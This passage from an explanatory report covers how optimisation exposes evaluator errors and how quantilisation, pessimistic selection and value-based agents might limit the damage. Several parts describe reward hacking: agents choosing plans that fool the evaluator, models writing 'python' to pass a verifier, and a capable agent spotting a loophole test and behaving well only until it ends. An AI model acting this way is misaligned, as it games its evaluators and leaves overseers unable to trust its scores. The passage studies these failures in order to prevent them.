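Developers can also replace the whole evaluator when a better one becomes available. If they replace it too often, the search has no stable target, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces its evaluator only at set points. The system searches for better AI agents by having agents edit their own code. Some agents do a task, such as writing scientific papers, and others evaluate the results.

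One reviewer stays fixed for a period and judges all the papers. Meanwhile, the search creates rival reviewers and tests them on papers that humans have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the rival that does best on this test takes over if it also beats the current reviewer. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible range. A rival that judges 9 out of 10 papers correctly has an estimate of about 64%. A current reviewer that judges 85 out of 100 correctly has an estimate of about 78%, so the rival does not replace it. This protects against random error, where a rival does well on a few papers by luck.

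The replacements become rarer as the search goes on, because each one requires rescoring old work. If they come after 100, 200, 400 evaluations and so on, the rescoring totals at most about twice the number of evaluations in the search.

Replacing the reviewers during the search seemed to improve paper writing. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers from the best AI writer found with a fixed reviewer, and 38.8% from a writer found with changing reviewers at about the same cost. One panel member came from the new system, but the gap remains without it (25.7% and 42.0%). No people reviewed the papers, so errors shared by the AI reviewers could explain some of the gain.

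The results on software tasks are stronger evidence, because they come from running tests. The system solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches were about equal at first, but then the one with the fixed evaluator stopped improving. The system used an AI code reviewer as well as the tests, so part of the gain may come from having a second evaluator rather than from replacing the evaluator during the search. On Olympiad proofs, the system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, a difference well within the margin of error.

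This system anchors each new evaluator to fixed human judgements. This prevents the evaluators from drifting together towards a standard of their own, but any systematic error in those judgements can pass to every new evaluator. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the system that the anchor also limits the evaluators to what it can measure.

The anchor may also provide little information about the outputs that the search produces. A reviewer from the search with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But similar rates are appropriate only if the AI-written papers are about as good as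 the human-written ones, and nobody had judged whether they were.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse model

Choosing an evaluator by its accuracy on a fixed test can make the results of training worse. Wang and colleagues' survey describes this problem for judges that reason before giving a verdict, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measured it in creative writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, as their definition of true quality. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, some that reasoned first and others that gave only a verdict.

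The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size tested. But in seven of eight comparisons, models trained against the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in true quality. Their average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Five of the eight differences were statistically clear. In a separate experiment, training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

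Liu and colleagues found the opposite, that models trained with reasoning judges scored much higher. The results may differ because each study favoured judges similar to the one that defined true quality. That judge reasoned before giving its verdict in Liu and colleagues' study but gave only a verdict in Raychev and colleagues'. Judges with the same format may share some of its systematic errors, so training that exploits those errors would look like an improvement. The two studies also trained their reasoning judges differently. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on the larger judge's reasoning, which they found to be essential, whereas Raychev and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts.

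Raychev and colleagues' other checks also give reason for caution. A different AI judge preferred the story from the verdict-only training in 42 of 80 pairs, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated outputs from that training began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues conclude that the reversal depends on their definition of quality and may not reflect what human readers prefer.

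Training against larger verdict-only judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. This result depends on the same definition of quality. A better way to choose an evaluator would be to train a model against each candidate and have people judge the outputs, although this takes far more work than measuring accuracy on a fixed test.

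## Does optimising less hard avoid the problem?

A developer who can't improve an evaluator can still search less hard, which exposes fewer of the evaluator's mistakes. Limiting KL divergence in training and stopping a molecular search early both do this. Quantilisation and pessimistic selection go further, with proven limits on the damage, but they give up some possible improvement. Another reply, about AI agents, is that the trouble comes from agents that aim for high scores, and that an agent with the right goals would have no reason to look for an evaluator's mistakes.

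### Quantilisation

A quantiliser ranks ordinary outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, whereas best-of-N takes the highest-scoring candidate. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests defining "ordinary" by weighting outputs according to how likely a person is to do the same thing. With q = 1 the quantiliser imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a full optimiser.

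Let p_old(y) be the ordinary probability of output y, and h(y) the harm it does that the score leaves out, which is never negative. A quantiliser gives outputs in the top fraction a probability of p_old(y)/q and all others zero, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Multiplying by the harm and adding up gives

expected harm = Σ p_new(y)·h(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p_old(y)·h(y).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its ordinary level. With q = 0.01, a fault found in one ordinary output in 100,000 appears in at most one in 1,000 selected outputs. It reaches that rate only if every faulty output scores in the top 1%. The proof does not depend on why the scores are wrong, so it covers both random and systematic errors.

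Best-of-100 has the same limit, because a faulty output can be chosen only if it is one of the 100 draws. But if scores follow a bell curve, the quantiliser's outputs average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on every output can achieve a higher average score than the quantiliser.

Quantilisation also reduces a risk of "satisficing", which means accepting any plan above a pass mark. A satisficer might accept a plan to build a second AI that optimises without limit. A quantiliser rarely chooses such a plan if people rarely do.

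### What quantilisation gives up

The cap applies to excellent outputs as well as harmful ones. If one ordinary output in a million contains a brilliant solution, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 returns one at most once in 10,000 attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a language model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, and that lowering q makes both more likely. Finding one output in the top fraction q also takes roughly 1/q samples.

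Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the trade-off as a formula. If ordinary outputs do an average hidden harm of k, the quantiliser's true performance is at least

average score of its outputs − k/q.

The table applies this to bell-curve scores with k = 0.01, measured in standard deviations of the score.

| q | Average score | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed performance |
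|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

A q of about 0.03 gives the best guarantee, but finding that value requires an estimate of k, which is hard to get because the score doesn't measure the harm. According to *When to use quantilization*, plain imitation gives the best guarantee for many scores. Quantilisation does better only if some fairly common outputs score much higher than average.

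The guarantee also weakens if outputs can have hidden benefits. Suppose half of ordinary outputs have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so the average is zero. If the harmful half also scores higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful outputs. Carey proves that when hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

Quantilising repeatedly can also weaken the protection. If an agent quantilises each step of a plan separately, each step can become up to 1/q times as likely, so a plan of n steps can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely. With q = 0.1 and five steps, a harmful plan that people follow one time in a million could occur one time in ten. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but good whole plans are much harder to find by sampling. Training a model on a quantiliser's outputs and then quantilising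 again multiplies the maximum increase in the same way.

This approach also depends on ordinary outputs being acceptable. A language model prompted to write as a good and capable person might instead write as someone who wrongly believes they are good. As q falls, the chance of selecting an unusual and dangerous character rises.

Carey tested quantilisation in three games with deliberately flawed scores, so the errors were systematic. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to move forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained on this score leaned over and fell. The quantilisers instead learned to imitate the highest-scoring of 3,835 attempts by people.

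The quantilisers performed better than the full optimisers in all three games. In the robot game, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat a model that imitated all the human attempts, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey notes that a network trained on a limited number of attempts only approximates a true quantiliser, so these results test the practical version more than the theorem.

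### Why best-of-N can get worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses selection with a fixed reward model, whose errors are therefore systematic. It measures the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between score and true quality on the starting model's outputs. Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the starting model. By the quantiliser argument, with squared error in place of harm, the selected output's expected squared error is therefore at most Nε². Its average error is then at most ε√N, a bound that grows with N.

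For example, suppose that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores every output correctly except one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score of 1. Then ε is 0.01.

| N | Chance of choosing a worthless output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.908 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.000 |

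Beyond about 100 candidates, further sampling mainly finds answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell when this happens, and the best number of candidates may differ from one prompt to the next.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' alternative separates the amount of computation from the strength of the optimisation. It aims to choose each output with probability

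p_new(y) = p_old(y) × max(0, (score of y − λ)/β).

β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method draws N outputs to estimate λ, then draws up to N more and returns the first one it accepts. It accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw.

In the example, β = 0.005 gives a threshold of about 0.9. Only outputs that score above 0.9 can win, and even a score of 1 makes an output only 20 times as likely as before. The worthless output therefore appears about 0.2% of the time, and average quality is about 0.965 however large N becomes. This is slightly below the 0.980 of best-of-100, but it doesn't collapse if the developer draws too many candidates. (A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would average 0.985.)

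The method is pessimistic because it treats high scores on rare outputs as unreliable. It maximises the average score minus β times a penalty that equals (C − 1)/2, where

C = average of p_new(y)/p_old(y), over outputs y of the new distribution.

Picking evenly from the best 1% of outputs gives C = 100.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a very rare output adds much less to it than to C. In the earlier power-law example, where a KL penalty failed, the model made answers with huge errors ten million times as common with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. C would be about 100,000, and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make those answers at most 100 times as common. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties that includes both KL divergence and quantilisation. At the quantilisation end, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio.

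### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues compare their method with any target distribution, such as an even choice among the best 1% of outputs. Ignoring constants, its true quality falls short of the target's by at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

where C is now calculated for the target. With the best β, which is ε/√C, the shortfall is about ε√C. More sampling can still reduce quality if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

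No selection method that leaves the reward model unchanged can guarantee a much smaller shortfall. Suppose the reward model gives every output the same score, but 1% of outputs are better by 10ε. Its average squared error is 0.01 × 100ε², or ε², and a target that picks only the better outputs gains about 10ε, which is ε√C with C = 100. A method that uses only scores and probabilities can't identify these outputs. The reward model's error therefore limits the result even with unlimited sampling and the best possible selection rule.

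Best-of-N comes close to the same guarantee if N is chosen well and the target doesn't make any output far more likely. For some targets that do, even the best N gives a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). With ε = 0.001 and C = 100, the shortfall is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for pessimistic selection.

The theorem assumes that scores and true quality lie within a fixed range and that the reward model's squared error is small on the given prompt, but a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail on one prompt. The guarantee is also weak if good outputs are extremely rare, because C is then very large. The best β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know, so they still have to tune β. The advantage over tuning N is that more computation is safe once they have chosen β.

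In an experiment on school maths problems, best-of-N became more accurate and then less accurate as N grew, while pessimistic selection didn't lose accuracy. The proxy score of pessimistic selection also stopped rising. In several other settings, pessimistic selection reached a higher peak than best-of-N. These results fit the theory, but the theorem guarantees only a minimum level of quality, not steady improvement.

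### How much search can human judgement withstand?

For very capable AI, some alignment researchers think that the choice of selection rule matters less than the limits of human judgement. For example, an AI might write sentences that a person rates from 1 to 100. The AI is useful only if it finds sentences that people rate more highly than any they could write themselves, so it must search harder than people do. But human judgement evolved to cope with persuasion by other humans, so these researchers argue that a much stronger search would find sentences that earn high ratings by exploiting the rater's weaknesses.

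Early web search engines had a milder version of this problem. Pages that mentioned "omelette" many times usually contained recipes, until advertisers began writing pages that repeated popular search terms. Judging pages by repeated words produced a systematic error, but it did little harm before anyone had a reason to look for it.

One reply is that people don't need such a strong search. Many copies of an AI with roughly human ability could do much useful work, including research on better evaluators. Others answer that it may be harder to train an AI to match human behaviour than to exceed it. For example, a program that beats a Go master is easier to build than one that plays exactly like that master. Neither side knows how much search human judgement can withstand, so neither can give a safe value for q or β.

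### Agents that value the goal itself

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Alex Turner argues that this danger comes from a particular design. Suppose people who want an AI to make diamonds build an agent that looks for the plan that an evaluator rates highest, based on how many diamonds it estimates the plan will produce. The agent pursues diamonds only as a way to get high ratings, so it would choose a plan that fools the evaluator if that plan were rated higher. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any evaluator of a real-world task, because there are so many possible plans.

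An agent that values diamonds would also estimate the results of its plans, but only to help it choose well. If it realised that a plan looked good only because of a mistake in its estimate, it would reject that plan, because it wouldn't produce diamonds. The agent could still make mistakes, and would suffer from the optimiser's curse if it compared many plans. But it would have a reason to check surprisingly high estimates, unlike an agent that values the rating, which has a reason to seek them.

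This argument is sound, but it applies only to how an agent chooses its plans. It doesn't cover best-of-N, where an outside procedure chooses among the candidates. Even if every candidate comes from a model with good values, picking the highest-scoring one out of a million still favours candidates that happen to be overrated.

### Can training produce such an agent?

Training also selects by scores, so an unreliable evaluator might instil the wrong values. Turner replies that rewards can shape an agent's values without matching them, as a chisel shapes a statue without resembling it. Rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and these need not include a desire for reward. The evaluator then has to be right about what the agent does in training, not about every plan it could imagine. Turner's main evidence is that people develop values such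 as caring for others through rewards in the brain, without coming to care only about those rewards.

Critics reply that the same problem arises during training. If the evaluator mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards them, the agent may come to value pictures. It would then pursue them as skilfully as another agent would pursue a high rating. Small mistakes can also give the agent too broad a goal. An agent that learned to value pretty, transparent stones might make diamonds but later switch to quartz because it is easier to make.

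Turner's side answers that values needn't be perfect. One student may care about school for the grades and another for the learning, and both will probably do well. An evaluator used to search over every possible plan has no such room for error, because a single badly overrated plan can decide the outcome. The critics accept that values can be slightly wrong, but say that an evaluator can also be good enough if the agent can't find the evaluator's remaining errors. They add that methods for improving human judgement, such as debate, would also help to instil values.

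Experiments on language models support part of each position. The models that learned to write "python" instead of doing arithmetic could do so without wanting to fool the verifier, since training strengthens whatever earns rewards. But models tended not to exploit verifier errors whose triggers were rare at the start of training, which fits Turner's claim that the evaluator's accuracy matters mainly for what the model actually does. The students in weak-to-strong experiments also avoided many of their supervisors' mistakes.

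Training can therefore produce better values than the evaluator's scores express, but probably not reliably if the evaluator makes systematic errors that the model encounters often and can learn. Avoiding such errors is less demanding than building an evaluator that no plan can fool, but it becomes harder as the model improves, because the model then produces outputs that nobody has checked. The scores can't confirm that training has succeeded, because an agent that values diamonds and one that values high ratings behave alike as long as making diamonds is the best way to get a high rating. Developers could test an agent by leaving a known loophole in the evaluator, although a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.
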